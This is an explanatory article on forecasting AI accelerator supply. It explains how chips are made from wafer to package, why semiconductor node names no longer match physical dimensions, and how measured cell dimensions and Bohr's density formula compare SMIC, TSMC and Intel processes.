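# Semiconductor node names, yield and wafer starts in forecasts of AI chip supply

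## How an AI accelerator is made, from wafer to package

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, which is mostly the multiplication of large tables of numbers. Examples include Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units and Huawei's Ascend series. The number that factories can make in a year limits how much computing power AI developers can buy, so governments, investors and researchers try to forecast it. They rarely see production figures, and usually work from the name of a manufacturing process ("3 nm", "18A"), the percentage of chips that work, and the number of silicon wafers a factory starts each month. The percentage and the wafer count describe different parts of production, while the process name describes no particular part. Mistakes in forecasts often come from applying one of the three to the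 wrong part.

Nvidia's Rubin GPU is a useful example of how an accelerator is made. Nvidia (2026) announced on 17 November that racks of Rubin GPUs had begun shipping in volume in its third quarter, which ended on 25 October. Nvidia designs Rubin but is "fabless", meaning that it owns no chip factories, or fabs. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the silicon. TSMC is a foundry, meaning that it manufactures chips that other companies design. China's SMIC is also a foundry and makes many of the chips that Huawei designs. Intel and Samsung both design and manufacture chips.

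The research institute Epoch AI notes in a 2026 comparison of Huawei and Nvidia that people use the word "chip" both for a single piece of silicon and for the finished device. The single piece is a die, and the finished device is a package, which can hold several dies. One Rubin GPU contains two large dies for computing, so anyone who reads a count of these dies as a count of GPUs will double the number of GPUs.

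### From blank wafer to tested die

Production starts with a wafer, a thin disc sliced from a bar of very pure silicon and polished smooth. Most wafers are 300 mm across, according to *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023), a guide written for the Dutch lithography machine maker ASML. Each blank wafer that enters the production line counts as one "wafer start".

The factory covers this disc with transistors, which are switches. In each one, current can flow along a short channel between two regions of silicon, and the voltage on an electrode over the channel, called the gate, turns the current on or off. Pure silicon conducts poorly, so the factory fires charged atoms into chosen spots to set how those spots conduct. A few transistors wired together can form a logic gate, a circuit that performs a basic logical operation and is different from the gate in a single transistor.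 Rubin has 336 billion transistors, according to Nvidia's *Inside NVIDIA Rubin GPU Architecture* (2026).

To connect the transistors, which form a single layer, the factory builds a stack of metal wiring layers above them. Insulator separates the wiring layers, and vertical metal plugs link them. The lowest layers have the finest wires because they must reach individual transistors. Thicker wires in the higher layers carry signals and power across the die.

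The factory makes all of this by repeating one cycle:

1. Machines deposit a thin film of material on the wafer.
2. They coat the film with photoresist, a substance that changes chemically under light.
3. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto the resist through a plate called a mask or reticle, which carries the design.
4. A developer washes away the exposed resist, and an etching step cuts the pattern into the film below.
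5. Where the circuit needs it, another machine implants ions, and the factory then strips off the remaining resist.

*How are microchips made?*, from the Belgian research centre imec, describes factories repeating the steps from patterning to ion implantation hundreds of times, first for the transistors and then for the metal paths. According to ASML's *How microchips are made*, a modern chip can have up to 100 layers, each aligned with the others to within nanometres, and the process can take up to four months. If it takes four months, a foundry that doubles its wafer starts in October will have no extra finished wafers until February.

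A speck of dust in the wrong place can ruin a die, so fabs keep their air about 10,000 times cleaner than the air outside, according to ASML. Some dies are still faulty, so test equipment touches fine probes to every die on the finished wafer and checks it electrically. The share of dies that pass is the die yield. A diamond saw then cuts the wafer apart. A wafer can hold thousands of small dies, but only a few dozen accelerator dies because they are so large. King Yuan Electronics, a Taiwanese company, does nearly all of Nvidia's chip testing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (2026).

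### Light, multi-patterning and the largest possible die

Lithography determines how small the transistors and wires can be, and the wavelength of the light matters most. Advanced fabs use two kinds of lithography machine. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nm, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm. Fabs that own EUV machines use them only for the finest layers and use DUV for the rest.

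A standard formula, the Rayleigh criterion, gives the limit:

half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next in a regular pattern. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and k₁ represents the difficulty of the printing process and cannot fall below 0.25 for a single exposure. The best DUV machines, which put a film of water between lens and wafer, have an aperture of 1.35 and a theoretical limit of lines about 72 nm apart. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3600D*, an EUV machine, has an aperture of only 0.33, but its much shorter wavelength lowers the limit to about 20 nm. Factories space lines somewhat wider than these limits because a process run at the limit would fail too often.

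A fab can use multi-patterning to make finer patterns than one DUV exposure permits. In the simplest version, it prints and etches every second line, then prints the missing lines in the gaps, so that two patterns with lines 80 nm apart combine into one with lines 40 nm apart. Another version prints a set of lines once, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines, leaving two thin walls where each line stood. Doing this twice gives four. Each extra pass takes machine time and adds risk, because it must line up with the passes before it. SMIC faces these drawbacks because US export controls restrict the sale of advanced lithography machines to China. Epoch AI expects that pushing DUV further would cut SMIC's throughput and raise its costs.

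Lithography also limits the size of a die. The machine exposes one rectangle of the wafer, shifts the wafer, and exposes the next. On the ASML machine above, that rectangle measures at most 26 mm by 33 mm, or 858 square millimetres, which is called the reticle limit. The limit depends on the machine and can be smaller in a new generation. ASML's next machines, known as High-NA EUV, print finer detail but cover less area in one exposure. TechSpot reported in September 2026 that ASML plans a larger mask to make up for the lost area.

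A designer who wants more silicon than the reticle limit allows has to use more than one die. Nvidia's Rubin has two compute dies, each at that limit, and a fast link inside the package makes them work as one GPU.

### Joining the dies and the memory

Ordinary memory on a circuit board cannot supply data to a compute die fast enough, so accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies placed right beside the compute dies. In the final specification, each Rubin has eight 36-gigabyte stacks with a total bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes a second, about 13% below Nvidia's earlier figure, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* (2026). Each stack contains twelve memory dies, so a Rubin needs 96 of them to go with its two compute dies. The memory dies come from different companies than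 the compute dies. Nvidia buys memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung, according to its *2026 Annual Report* (2026).

The thousands of connections between compute dies and memory are far too dense for a circuit board, so TSMC makes them with a packaging process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). The packager prepares a separate wafer that carries dense wiring but no computing circuits. It places tested compute dies and HBM stacks side by side on this wafer, joins them to it with microscopic solder bumps, and cuts the wafer into modules. The piece of the wiring wafer in each module is called the interposer. The packager then mounts each module on a substrate, a small board that connects the silicon above to the circuit board below.

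This second wafer can confuse wafer counts, because analysts quote figures for "CoWoS wafers" beside figures for the logic wafers that hold the compute dies, and the two cannot be added. A CoWoS wafer also holds fewer packages as the packages grow. Since 2024, TSMC has made interposers in volume at 3.5 times the reticle limit, or roughly 3,000 square millimetres. Epoch AI describes a TSMC roadmap that reaches 5.5 times in 2026, 9.5 times in 2027 and 14 times in 2028. If designers use these larger sizes, a packaging line that processes the same number of wafers will produce fewer, larger accelerators.

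TSMC shares this work with other companies. The packaging companies Amkor and SPIL are adding capacity for Nvidia with Nvidia's money, and a small group of firms, including Ibiden, Unimicron and Samsung Electro-Mechanics, make the substrates. TSMC still controls most CoWoS capacity, but a forecast for 2028 based only on TSMC's lines will miss some packages.

Packages are tested again after assembly. The share that pass is the packaging yield, and a failure at this stage is expensive because it usually wastes two good compute dies and eight good memory stacks. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai (Foxconn) and Wistron build the packages that pass into servers, in Rubin's case mostly racks of 72 GPUs. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that the first production shipments of Rubin brought Nvidia nearly $20 billion. Racks are already running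 at Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle Cloud.

### The supply identity

The chain reduces to one line of arithmetic:

**accelerators = wafers finished × gross dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per accelerator**

Gross dies per wafer is the number of whole dies that fit on a wafer, working or not. "Dies" means compute dies throughout. Rubin also has smaller dies that handle its connections to other chips, and these dies need a separate calculation.

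In an invented example, a foundry finishes 1,000 wafers with 60 gross dies on each, which makes 60,000 dies. At a die yield of 60%, 36,000 work. Each accelerator uses two dies, so the packager can assemble 18,000 accelerators. At a packaging yield of 95%, 17,100 reach the customer.

This calculation assumes that the packager has enough of every other input. Eighteen thousand accelerators with eight HBM stacks each need 144,000 stacks. If the memory makers deliver only 100,000, the packager can assemble 12,500 accelerators, of which 11,875 will work, and 11,000 good compute dies will stay in storage. A forecast based only on wafers would be 44% too high, and extra wafers would only add to the dies in storage. A shortage of CoWoS capacity would limit output in the same way. The identity therefore gives an upper limit, and the scarcest input determines actual output.

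Any of the inputs can be the scarce one. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, a set of estimates covering 2024 and 2025, treats logic wafers, CoWoS and HBM as the three main bottlenecks and finds that all three have been in tight supply since 2023. Accelerators use these inputs at different times. Epoch assumes that logic wafers go into a chip about 12 weeks before its sale, and packaging capacity and memory about 8 weeks before. At the end of September 2025, some of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, the generation before Rubin, were half-built, having used logic wafers but no CoWoS capacity or HBM. Dividing one quarter's wafers by the same quarter's sales therefore gives a misleading ratio in a period of fast growth.

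A node name such as "3 nm" is a manufacturer's label for a process. It doesn't specify the number of wafers, the die size or the yield, so "1,000 wafers at 3 nm" doesn't necessarily mean more chips than "1,000 wafers at 5 nm".

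## How process nodes got their names

Until the 1990s, the number in a node name was a measurable length on the chip. The two lengths that mattered were gate length and metal half-pitch. Gate length is the distance the gate covers along a transistor's channel, and a shorter gate usually meant a faster switch. Metal half-pitch is half the center-to-center distance between adjacent wires in the tightest wiring layer, and a smaller half-pitch let designers pack circuits more densely. The two lengths were nearly equal for decades, so one number could describe both speed and density.

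Each new generation made both lengths about 30% shorter. As the journalist Samuel Moore explains in *The Node Is Nonsense*, a 30% cut doubles the number of transistors in a given area. A rectangle with sides 0.7 times as long has 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 times the area. The industry aimed for regular doubling, known as Moore's law after the Intel co-founder Gordon Moore. Node names fell along with the lengths, from 350 nm to 250, 180 and 130.

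Gate length and half-pitch diverged during the 1990s. According to IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2020 Edition Executive Summary* (2020), the boom in personal computers pushed manufacturers to bring out a new generation every two years instead of every three or four. They also began cutting the gate to 60% of its previous length each time, because shorter gates let processors run at higher frequencies. The half-pitch of the wires shrank more slowly, to about 70% each generation. If both lengths start at 350 nm, then three generations later the half-pitch is 120 nm and the gate is 76 nm. Actual chips were close to this, with 70 nm gates in the "130 nm" generation.

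Manufacturers could now name a process after its half-pitch or its gate length. A few averaged the two, which gave a smaller number than the half-pitch alone, and some later used only the gate length. According to IEEE, companies eventually set each new name at 70% of the previous generation's.

Then the gates almost stopped shrinking, because processors could not shed any more heat and very short gates leaked current. Engineers improved transistors in other ways, such as stretching or squeezing the silicon so that charge moves through it faster. In 2011 Intel changed the transistor's shape for its "22 nm" generation. In the new design, the FinFET, the channel stands up from the silicon as a thin fin and the gate wraps around it. According to Moore, the gates were 26 nm long, the fins were 8 nm wide and the metal half-pitch was 40 nm. None of these dimensions is 22 nm, and under the old half-pitch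 rule Intel would have had to call the process "40 nm".

Writers disagree about when names stopped matching measurements, mostly because they have different events in mind. Moore chose the mid-1990s, when gate length and half-pitch stopped agreeing. Some accounts give 1997, during the same period of fast gate shrinking. An earlier IEEE Spectrum article puts the break around 2000, when physics began to prevent engineers from shrinking the whole transistor. Dates around 2011 refer to when the gate became longer than the name. SemiWiki, a chip industry website, compared gate lengths with node names at Intel and TSMC. The two matched down to 500 nm, the gate was shorter than the name from there to 32 nm, and it was longer once FinFETs arrived. All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* also gives a late date, the 22 and 28 nm generation. The mid-1990s date is the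 safest for reading old specifications, since later names could no longer give both lengths.

### How a manufacturer picks a name

Manufacturers name their own process nodes, and no outside body approves the names. Most companies have continued the old sequence, in which each number is about 70% of the one before. This gives 10, 7 and 5, then 3 and 2 with generous rounding. The chip reference site WikiChip calls the names a self-fulfilling prophecy driven by Moore's law. The actual transistor features are much larger. For example, "7 nm" transistors have gates about 15 nm long, according to IEEE Spectrum.

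Companies used the same names for processes of different densities, which put Intel at a disadvantage. Its "10 nm" process was closer in density to the "7 nm" processes of TSMC and Samsung, so a customer comparing names would have thought Intel was a generation further behind than it was. In July 2021 Intel renamed its processes and dropped the unit. The newest version of its 10 nm process, until then "10 nm Enhanced SuperFin", became Intel 7, and the planned 7 nm process became Intel 4. In *Redefining Compute Through Process and Packaging*, Intel says the change is meant to give customers a more accurate view of processes across the industry, and acknowledges that names had stopped matching physical lengths many years before.

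Intel had a fair case for renaming its nodes, because the new names probably misled customers less than the old ones. But the renaming didn't change the chips themselves. A forecaster whose data series records "Intel 10 nm" before 2021 and "Intel 7" afterwards could easily mistake the new label for a technical advance.

After Intel 3, Intel began naming its nodes in angstroms, or tenths of a nanometre, so 20A would be "2 nm" and 18A "1.8 nm". It dropped 20A in September 2024 in favour of 18A, which entered volume production in late 2025. TSMC puts the A first, as in A16 and A14. Like the earlier numbers, these don't match physical dimensions. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* gives the distance from one gate to the next as 50 nm on 18A and 45 nm on N3, an older TSMC process whose name suggests larger features. Gate spacing alone doesn't determine which process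 is denser.

TSMC and Samsung have each sold a 5 nm process under a 4 nm name. TechInsights, a company that cuts chips open and measures them, examined MediaTek's Dimensity 9000, a phone processor and the first chip TSMC made on its "4 nm" N4 process. The chip's critical dimensions were exactly those of TSMC's earlier N5 chips. TechInsights also found that Samsung's 4LPX process, used to make Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Gen 1, was physically no different from Samsung's 5 nm process, 5LPE.

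*Nanometer Nonsense*, Linley Gwennap's editorial for TechInsights, offers an explanation for each. It argues that TSMC moved N4 production forward two quarters from the second quarter of 2022 to deny Samsung bragging rights, because Samsung had announced 4 nm production for late 2021. Samsung, meanwhile, sold some Galaxy S22 models with its own Exynos 2200, made on a genuine 4 nm process, and others with the Snapdragon. Buyers might have preferred the Exynos models if the Snapdragon had been labeled a 5 nm part.

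The measurements are solid evidence, but Gwennap inferred the motives. He concedes that 4LPX may have had some other benefit that justified a new name, though he thinks the name should have been 5LPX. By his account, the genuine 4 nm process did worse than the relabelled ones. Samsung rushed it into production, defect rates were high and the Exynos was in short supply, so most Galaxy S22 phones got the Snapdragon. Even a real step from 5 nm to 4 nm was small, reducing length by 5% and area by about 10%.

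TSMC's later 4 nm processes are close relatives of N5. The family includes N5, N5P, N4, N4P and N4X, and TSMC claimed only 6% more transistors per unit of area for N4P than for N5. Nvidia's H100, a GPU two generations older than Rubin, uses a process called "4N", and the Blackwell GPUs that followed use "4NP". Both are versions of TSMC's process adapted for Nvidia, and both belong to the 5 nm family. 4N is easy to mistake for N4, and 4NP for N4P. Readers may also count a "5 nm" chip and a "4 nm" accelerator as products of two process generations when they come from one.

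SMIC names its processes N+1, N+2 and N+3, for steps beyond its 14 nm generation, rather than by length. Analysts measure a chip, compare it with TSMC's and Samsung's processes and assign it to the nearest nanometre "class", which for N+2 was 7 nm. N+3 is harder to place. In December 2025 TechInsights identified it in the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor, and described it as a scaled-down development of SMIC's 7 nm-class technology that was approaching a true 5 nm equivalent. Press reports often shorten this to "5 nm", although the measured density is lower than that of either TSMC's or Samsung's 5 nm process. A class is a judgement of similarity in size and doesn't cover yield or the cost of the extra steps that SMIC needs without EUV.

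If the numbers in node names were lengths, area would fall with the square of the number, so a step from 3 to 2 would leave (2 ÷ 3)² = 0.44 of the area. Area usually shrinks far less than that. The reporter Dave Lammers writes that TSMC's N2 meets all the company's targets for a full new generation, with 15% more speed, 30% less power and a 1.15-fold improvement in area, which leaves about 0.87 of the old area. Intel claims on a support page (2024) that logic density roughly doubled from Intel 7 to Intel 4.

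| Change of name | Area left if the number were a length | Area left, as reported | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 10 nm Enhanced SuperFin to Intel 7 | 0.49 | 1.0 | New name for the same process |
| Intel 7 to Intel 4 | 0.33 | about 0.5 | Intel, for logic |
| TSMC N5 to the first N4 chip | 0.64 | 1.0 | Gwennap |
| Samsung 5LPE to 4LPX | 0.64 | 1.0 | Gwennap |
| TSMC N3 to N2 | 0.44 | about 0.87 | Lammers |

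The figures in the reported column are only rough guides, because they mix company claims with outside measurements and the companies don't all measure the same kind of circuit. Even so, a drop in the node number has come with anything from a doubling of transistor density to no change.

### What the industry roadmap defines

No standards body defines what "5 nm" means. The closest equivalent is a shared forecast that the industry publishes so that equipment makers know which problems they have to solve and by when. The US chip industry started it in 1992, and it became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) in 1998, when industry associations in Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined.

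The ITRS once defined a node as the smallest half-pitch of contacted metal lines on any product. For many years that product was DRAM, the main memory of computers. Under the ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003), a new generation arrived only when one manufacturer shipped more than 10,000 chips a month made with production tools and a second company began production within three months. An early launch by a single company, like that of N4, would not have counted as the arrival of a new generation.

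In 2003 the ITRS committee added "hp", for half-pitch, to its own node labels because press announcements about logic "nodes" were causing confusion. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2011 Edition Executive Summary* (2011) no longer used the term "technology node", partly because press releases were still causing confusion and partly because different products now shrank at different rates, so no single length could represent them all. For 2011 the roadmap listed a half-pitch of 22 nm for flash memory, 36 nm for DRAM and 38 nm for processor wiring, along with a gate length of 24 nm for fast processors.

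Intel's "22 nm" process of the same year had a 40 nm half-pitch and 26 nm gates, each within 2 nm of the roadmap's figure for processors. The industry had accurate shared figures, but companies used other numbers in their process names.

IEEE took over the roadmap in 2016 as the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), and its *IRDS™ Roadmap* page lists a 2025 update. The chapter on logic, *More Moore*, sets out physical, electrical and reliability requirements for the next 15 years. It prints the industry's node labels beside its own figures but doesn't define them. IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2020 Update More Moore* (2020) notes that manufacturers have reached no consensus on naming. The labels in the roadmap's tables are also calculated, with a 0.71× reduction for each step, according to the table notes reproduced in HPCwire's *IEEE Releases Expansive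 2018 Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2019).

The dimensions that IEEE's roadmap lists for "5 nm" have changed from edition to edition. The two useful ones are contacted gate pitch, the smallest distance from one gate to the next with room for a contact, and metal pitch, the full distance from one wire to the next. The 2017 edition gave 42 and 24 nm, the 2020 edition 48 and 36 nm, and the 2021 update 51 and 30 nm. Multiplying each pair gives rough areas of 1,008, 1,728 and 1,530 square nanometres, so the 2017 area is 42% smaller than the 2020 one. These dimensions are forecasts, and IEEE was right to revise them, but they cannot define "5 nm".

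Under the original definition, a node's name was half its metal pitch. IEEE calculated that, with a 36 nm pitch, the industry in 2020 was "barely in the 18 nm generation", regardless of the names companies used.

### GMT and LMC

Two groups proposed replacements for node names in 2020. Paolo Gargini, an Intel veteran who chairs the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, wanted a label made of three measurements: contacted gate pitch (G), metal pitch (M) and the number of tiers of transistors stacked on the chip (T). The roadmap's "5 nm" generation would become G48M36T1.

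Brian Cline of the processor designer Arm told Moore that the two pitches are the "least common denominator" of logic, and that their product is a good estimate of the smallest possible area for a transistor. For G48M36 that is 1,728 square nanometres, or about 580 million transistors per square millimetre. Real circuits need more space. The densest memory array that anyone had published on TSMC's 5 nm process held 286 million transistors per square millimetre. IEEE's notes on the label list several other things that affect area, including the height of standard cells, the ready-made logic gates that designers use to build circuits.

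The T is there because pitches will eventually stop shrinking. Gargini expected lithography to reach its limit around 2029, after which manufacturers would have to stack transistors to fit in more. The 2020 roadmap lists the same pitches, G38M16, for 2031 and 2034, but with two tiers in 2031 and four in 2034. The industry node labels still fall from "1.0" to "0.7", each followed by "eq" for "equivalent".

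The other proposal came from a group of academics, several with ties to TSMC or Intel, who met at Berkeley in June 2019. They worried that students saw node numbers falling towards zero and concluded that chip technology was nearly finished. They wanted a measure that would rise with progress and describe whole computers. Their LMC label gives three densities per square millimetre: logic transistors, cells of main memory, and connections between logic and memory. This suits accelerators, which use HBM, better than a pitch does.

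The group did not specify how to measure logic density, and the result depends heavily on the method. Early in 2020, IEEE Spectrum reported the group's figures for the best available technology as 38 million logic transistors, 383 million memory cells and 12,000 connections. Moore's article in July gave 260 million, 200 million and 12,000. Logic density had not risen sevenfold in a few months, so the two sets must count different things. Cline's objection was about this part of the label. Arm had tried to find a single measure of logic density and given up, because processors differ in how much of their area is logic and how much is SRAM, the fast memory built into the die. It measured blocks of complete processor designs instead.

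Michael Mayberry, then Intel's chief technology officer, liked the idea of a measure for whole systems and thought that an agreed measure, even an imperfect one, would be more useful than node branding. He wanted LMC to specify what each number covered, for instance whether the memory had to sit in the same package as the processor. He also doubted that any single number could capture how good a process is, because performance, power and cost matter as well as density. Gregg Bartlett of GlobalFoundries saw little need for a new metric, since only a few manufacturers and customers still depended on scaling to ever smaller sizes. GlobalFoundries had given up on its own 7 nm process in 2018.

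Mayberry's objection is the strongest one against using either label to judge quality. It is weaker against GMT as a description, because G48M36T1 specifies quantities that a rival can measure.

Neither label has replaced node names. The IRDS put the GMT notation in its own tables, but TSMC, Samsung and Intel still sell N2, SF2 and 18A. Research organisations use the same kind of names, as in the roadmap imec presented in 2026, which runs from N2 through A14 to "0.3 nm" in 2038. A company with a flattering node name has little reason to replace it with two pitches that customers can compare directly with a competitor's.

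### Why names remain useful

Within one company, node names put processes in order, so customers can see that N3 came after N5 and that N3P is a variant of N3. Each name also identifies a set of design rules, which are the smallest widths, gaps and overlaps that the factory has committed to printing reliably. Chip designers follow the rules of one process and use standard cells made for it, so moving a finished design from TSMC's N5 to its N3, or a TSMC N3 layout to Samsung's "3 nm" process, takes a great deal of redesign. A colour or a letter could identify the rules as well as a number does, as SMIC's names show.

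Node names also helped companies plan together by giving chipmakers, their suppliers and their customers a common target, according to IEEE Spectrum. Gwennap's complaint about N4 and 4LPX depends on names having kept some of this usefulness. He wrote that foundries had not tied names strictly to density for some time, but that a smaller number had at least indicated some progress.

Recording a node's full name helps a forecaster find other data. "4NP" identifies the Blackwell compute die as a TSMC product of the N5 family, which narrows down the factories that could have made it and the defect figures that might apply. "4 nm" could also refer to a Samsung process that has different dimensions and a different defect rate and isn't used to make Blackwell.

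## Comparing processes by measured dimensions and transistor density

A forecaster can compare a TSMC process with one from SMIC or Intel by using physical measurements instead of node names. Specialist laboratories buy phones and laptops, remove the processors, slice through them and photograph the cross-sections with an electron microscope. The distances between wires can be compared directly across companies. From a few such distances, analysts can calculate how many transistors a process fits into a square millimetre.

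SMIC's N+3 is a good test of this approach because its name contains no length. In June 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis published the first findings of its new teardown laboratory, STEEL. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) compares Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro, a phone processor that SMIC makes on N+3, with MediaTek's Helio G99, a cheap phone processor that TSMC makes on N6. Both processes descend from their makers' 7 nm-class generations. TSMC has EUV lithography for N6, while SMIC has only DUV.

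### What makes a logic cell small

A foundry offers its standard cells in libraries. All the cells in a library normally have the same height, so they fit side by side in rows, and cells with more transistors are wider. Each cell's width is a whole number of contacted gate pitches (CGP), and its area is its width times its height.

CGP has almost stopped shrinking. It is 57 nm on both N+3 and N6, and STEEL Team and colleagues put the practical limit at 48 nm even with EUV, because yield and process control suffer below that. Recent progress has come mostly from making cells shorter.

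Wiring limits how short a cell can be. The lowest wiring layer, M0 ("metal zero"), runs along the row and connects transistors inside each cell. A cell must be tall enough to fit several parallel M0 wires and, on most processes, the wide power rails along its top and bottom edges. A smaller metal pitch makes cells shorter by putting the wires closer together, and designers can also use fewer wires.

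Transistors also take up cell height. A FinFET transistor usually has several fins side by side, and extra fins carry more current, which makes the cell faster but taller. The first FinFET generations used three or four fins per transistor, while the dense cells of N+3 and N6 use two. WikiChip's *IEDM 2017 + ISSCC 2018* explains that manufacturers could remove fins because taller, more closely packed fins still gave each transistor enough current. The fins on N+3 are about 9.5 times as tall as they are wide, against 7.8 times on N6.

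Two layout techniques save more space. The first makes cells shorter by placing each gate's metal contact directly over the active part of the gate, where current flows beneath. Older processes put the contact off to one side, over insulation. N+3 uses this technique and N6 does not. The second makes cells narrower by using a "single diffusion break" to electrically isolate neighbouring cells in a row. This takes up one gate pitch, while older layouts used two. Both N+3 and N6 use this technique.

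### Bohr's formula

The oldest way to compare processes by these dimensions is to multiply gate pitch by metal pitch, the two lengths in the GMT label. According to WikiChip, this method stopped working when manufacturers began to cut the number of wires per cell, because removing a wire does not change the product. Dividing a finished chip's transistor count by its area has a different flaw, because the result depends on how much cache memory the designers included and how fast they wanted the chip to run.

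In 2017 Mark Bohr, who directed process architecture at Intel, proposed a measure between these two extremes. Bohr, in *Let’s clear up the node naming mess*, asked every chipmaker to publish the density of two common cells, weighted to reflect the ratio of very small to very large cells in typical designs:

**density = 0.6 × (NAND2 transistors ÷ NAND2 cell area) + 0.4 × (scan flip-flop transistors ÷ scan flip-flop cell area)**

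A NAND2 is one of the simplest logic gates, with two inputs and four transistors. A scan flip-flop is much larger. It stores one bit between steps of a calculation and has extra circuitry for testing the finished chip. Analysts usually give the density in millions of transistors per square millimetre (MTr/mm²). Bohr wanted companies to report SRAM cell size separately.

Intel stood to benefit from this proposal because its "10 nm" process was denser than the name suggested. But outsiders can check the formula against a real chip. Intel reported 100.8 million transistors per square millimetre for its 10 nm process. WikiChip calculated 102.9 from the dimensions, and the semiconductor blog Angstronomics got 100.3.

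The teardown gives all the inputs to the formula for N+3 and N6. A NAND2 cell is three gate pitches wide on a process with single diffusion breaks. Cell height is 228 nm on N+3 and 240 nm on N6.

- N+3: 4 ÷ (3 × 57 nm × 228 nm) = 4 transistors in 38,988 nm², or about 103 MTr/mm²
- N6: 4 ÷ (3 × 57 nm × 240 nm) = 4 transistors in 41,040 nm², or about 97 MTr/mm²

For the flip-flop, Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* assumes 32 transistors in a cell 19 gate pitches wide. That gives about 130 million transistors per square millimetre for N+3 and 123 for N6. With the 60% and 40% weights, the totals are 113.4 and 107.7, which match the figures that STEEL Team and colleagues report. With these cell widths, the formula simplifies to 1.474 million divided by the product of CGP and cell height, both in nanometres.

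Since the gate pitches are equal, the whole 5% difference between the two processes comes from 12 nm of cell height.

TSMC's N6 is denser than N7 even though the dense cells of both processes are 240 nm tall with a 57 nm gate pitch. N7 uses double diffusion breaks, which add one gate pitch to the width of each cell, and Angstronomics calculates its density at 90.6 MTr/mm². N6 uses single diffusion breaks, and that change alone raises the density to 107.7 MTr/mm², a 19% gain that a comparison based only on pitches would miss.

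The formula also predicts changes in chip area fairly well. Between N+2 and N+3, SMIC cut both CGP and cell height by about 9.5%, which should shrink a block of logic by 18%. Huawei's middle-sized processor core shrank by about 22% between the Kirin 9020 (N+2) and the Kirin 9030 (N+3), with little change in design. The teardown attributes most of that to the process and the rest to a better layout. Layout quality can therefore matter at least as much as a difference of a few percent between two processes, such as N+3's lead over N6.

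Density figures taken from company announcements can be much further off. TSMC said that N5 packed logic about 1.8 times as densely as N7, and for years analysts multiplied N7's density by that ratio to get 171 MTr/mm² for N5. Angstronomics began to doubt the figure when Apple's A14, the first N5 chip, averaged only 134 MTr/mm². It then took scaled microscope images of the A15, a later N5 chip, and measured an average cell height of 210 nm and an average gate pitch of 51 nm. These dimensions give a density of 137.6 MTr/mm², so the accepted figure was 24% too high. TSMC had based its ratio on a complete Arm processor core laid out on each process. Designers can lay out such a core to save area or to run faster, and a foundry can pick which layouts to compare.

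### Why tighter wires did not make N+3 denser than 18A

The teardown drew attention mainly for the spacing of the M0 wires on SMIC's N+3, which is 32.5 nm. The spacing is 36 nm in Panther Lake, the laptop processor that Intel makes on 18A, so SMIC had printed tighter wires with DUV than Intel had with EUV.

The product of the two pitches is nearly the same for N+3 (57 × 32.5 = 1,853 nm²) and Panther Lake (50 × 36 = 1,800 nm²), but their cells differ greatly in size. Tom's Hardware's *Intel details 18A process technology* reports that Intel has disclosed a 50 nm gate pitch for 18A and two libraries, a dense one with cells 160 nm tall and a fast one with cells 180 nm tall. The short form of Bohr's formula gives 184 MTr/mm² for the dense library, against 113 for N+3. Most of this gap comes from cell height, which accounts for a factor of 1.43, while gate pitch accounts for a factor of 1.14.

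N+3 cells are taller partly because they include power rails, which run along the top and bottom of each cell. The rails are 55 nm wide, more than twice the width of the other M0 wires. Neighbouring rows share a rail, so the rails take up about 55 nm of each row's 228 nm height, nearly a quarter. Five signal wires have to fit in the rest. The cell is about seven M0 pitches tall.

On 18A, Intel moved the power wiring to the back of the wafer, a design it calls PowerVia. Tiny vertical connections inside every cell bring power to the transistors from behind, which leaves all the front wiring free for signals. The published dimensions are consistent with a cell only five M0 pitches tall, since the cell heights of 160 nm and 180 nm are five times the M0 pitches of 32 nm and 36 nm. A cell can therefore be shorter even if its wires are further apart.

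18A supports a 32 nm M0 pitch, slightly tighter than SMIC's. Panther Lake has a looser 36 nm pitch because Intel built it largely from the fast library, according to STEEL Team and colleagues. N+3 is 31% less dense than that library, which works out at 164 MTr/mm².

A loose pitch also saves money. SMIC needs quadruple patterning for M0, while Intel can print its lowest layers with a single EUV exposure. Intel (2026) claims that printing directly at a loose pitch cuts mask count by up to 44% at two of the lowest signal layers, which helps offset the cost of the extra wiring on the back.

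M0 is also a poor layer for judging a process, because it only connects transistors inside a cell. Signals between cells run on higher layers, starting with M2, and the M2 pitch on N+3 is 40 nm, the same as on N6. Although SMIC's M0 pitch is 19% tighter than TSMC's, designers wiring a large block on N+3 still have to use N6-class wires.

Back-side power explains only part of Intel's lead, although some press accounts emphasize it heavily. Intel measured blocks that were 6% to 11% smaller with back-side power, depending on its assumptions about the power grid, which is far too little to explain a 62% difference in density. Intel 3, the process before 18A, has ordinary FinFETs, front-side power wiring, and dense cells 210 nm tall with a 50 nm gate pitch. Its density is 140 MTr/mm², already 24% higher than N+3's. Intel had also narrowed the space between the two types of transistor within a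 cell on Intel 4, which SMIC had yet to do on N+3. The new transistors on 18A, in which the gate surrounds a stack of thin silicon ribbons, account for some of the remaining gain.

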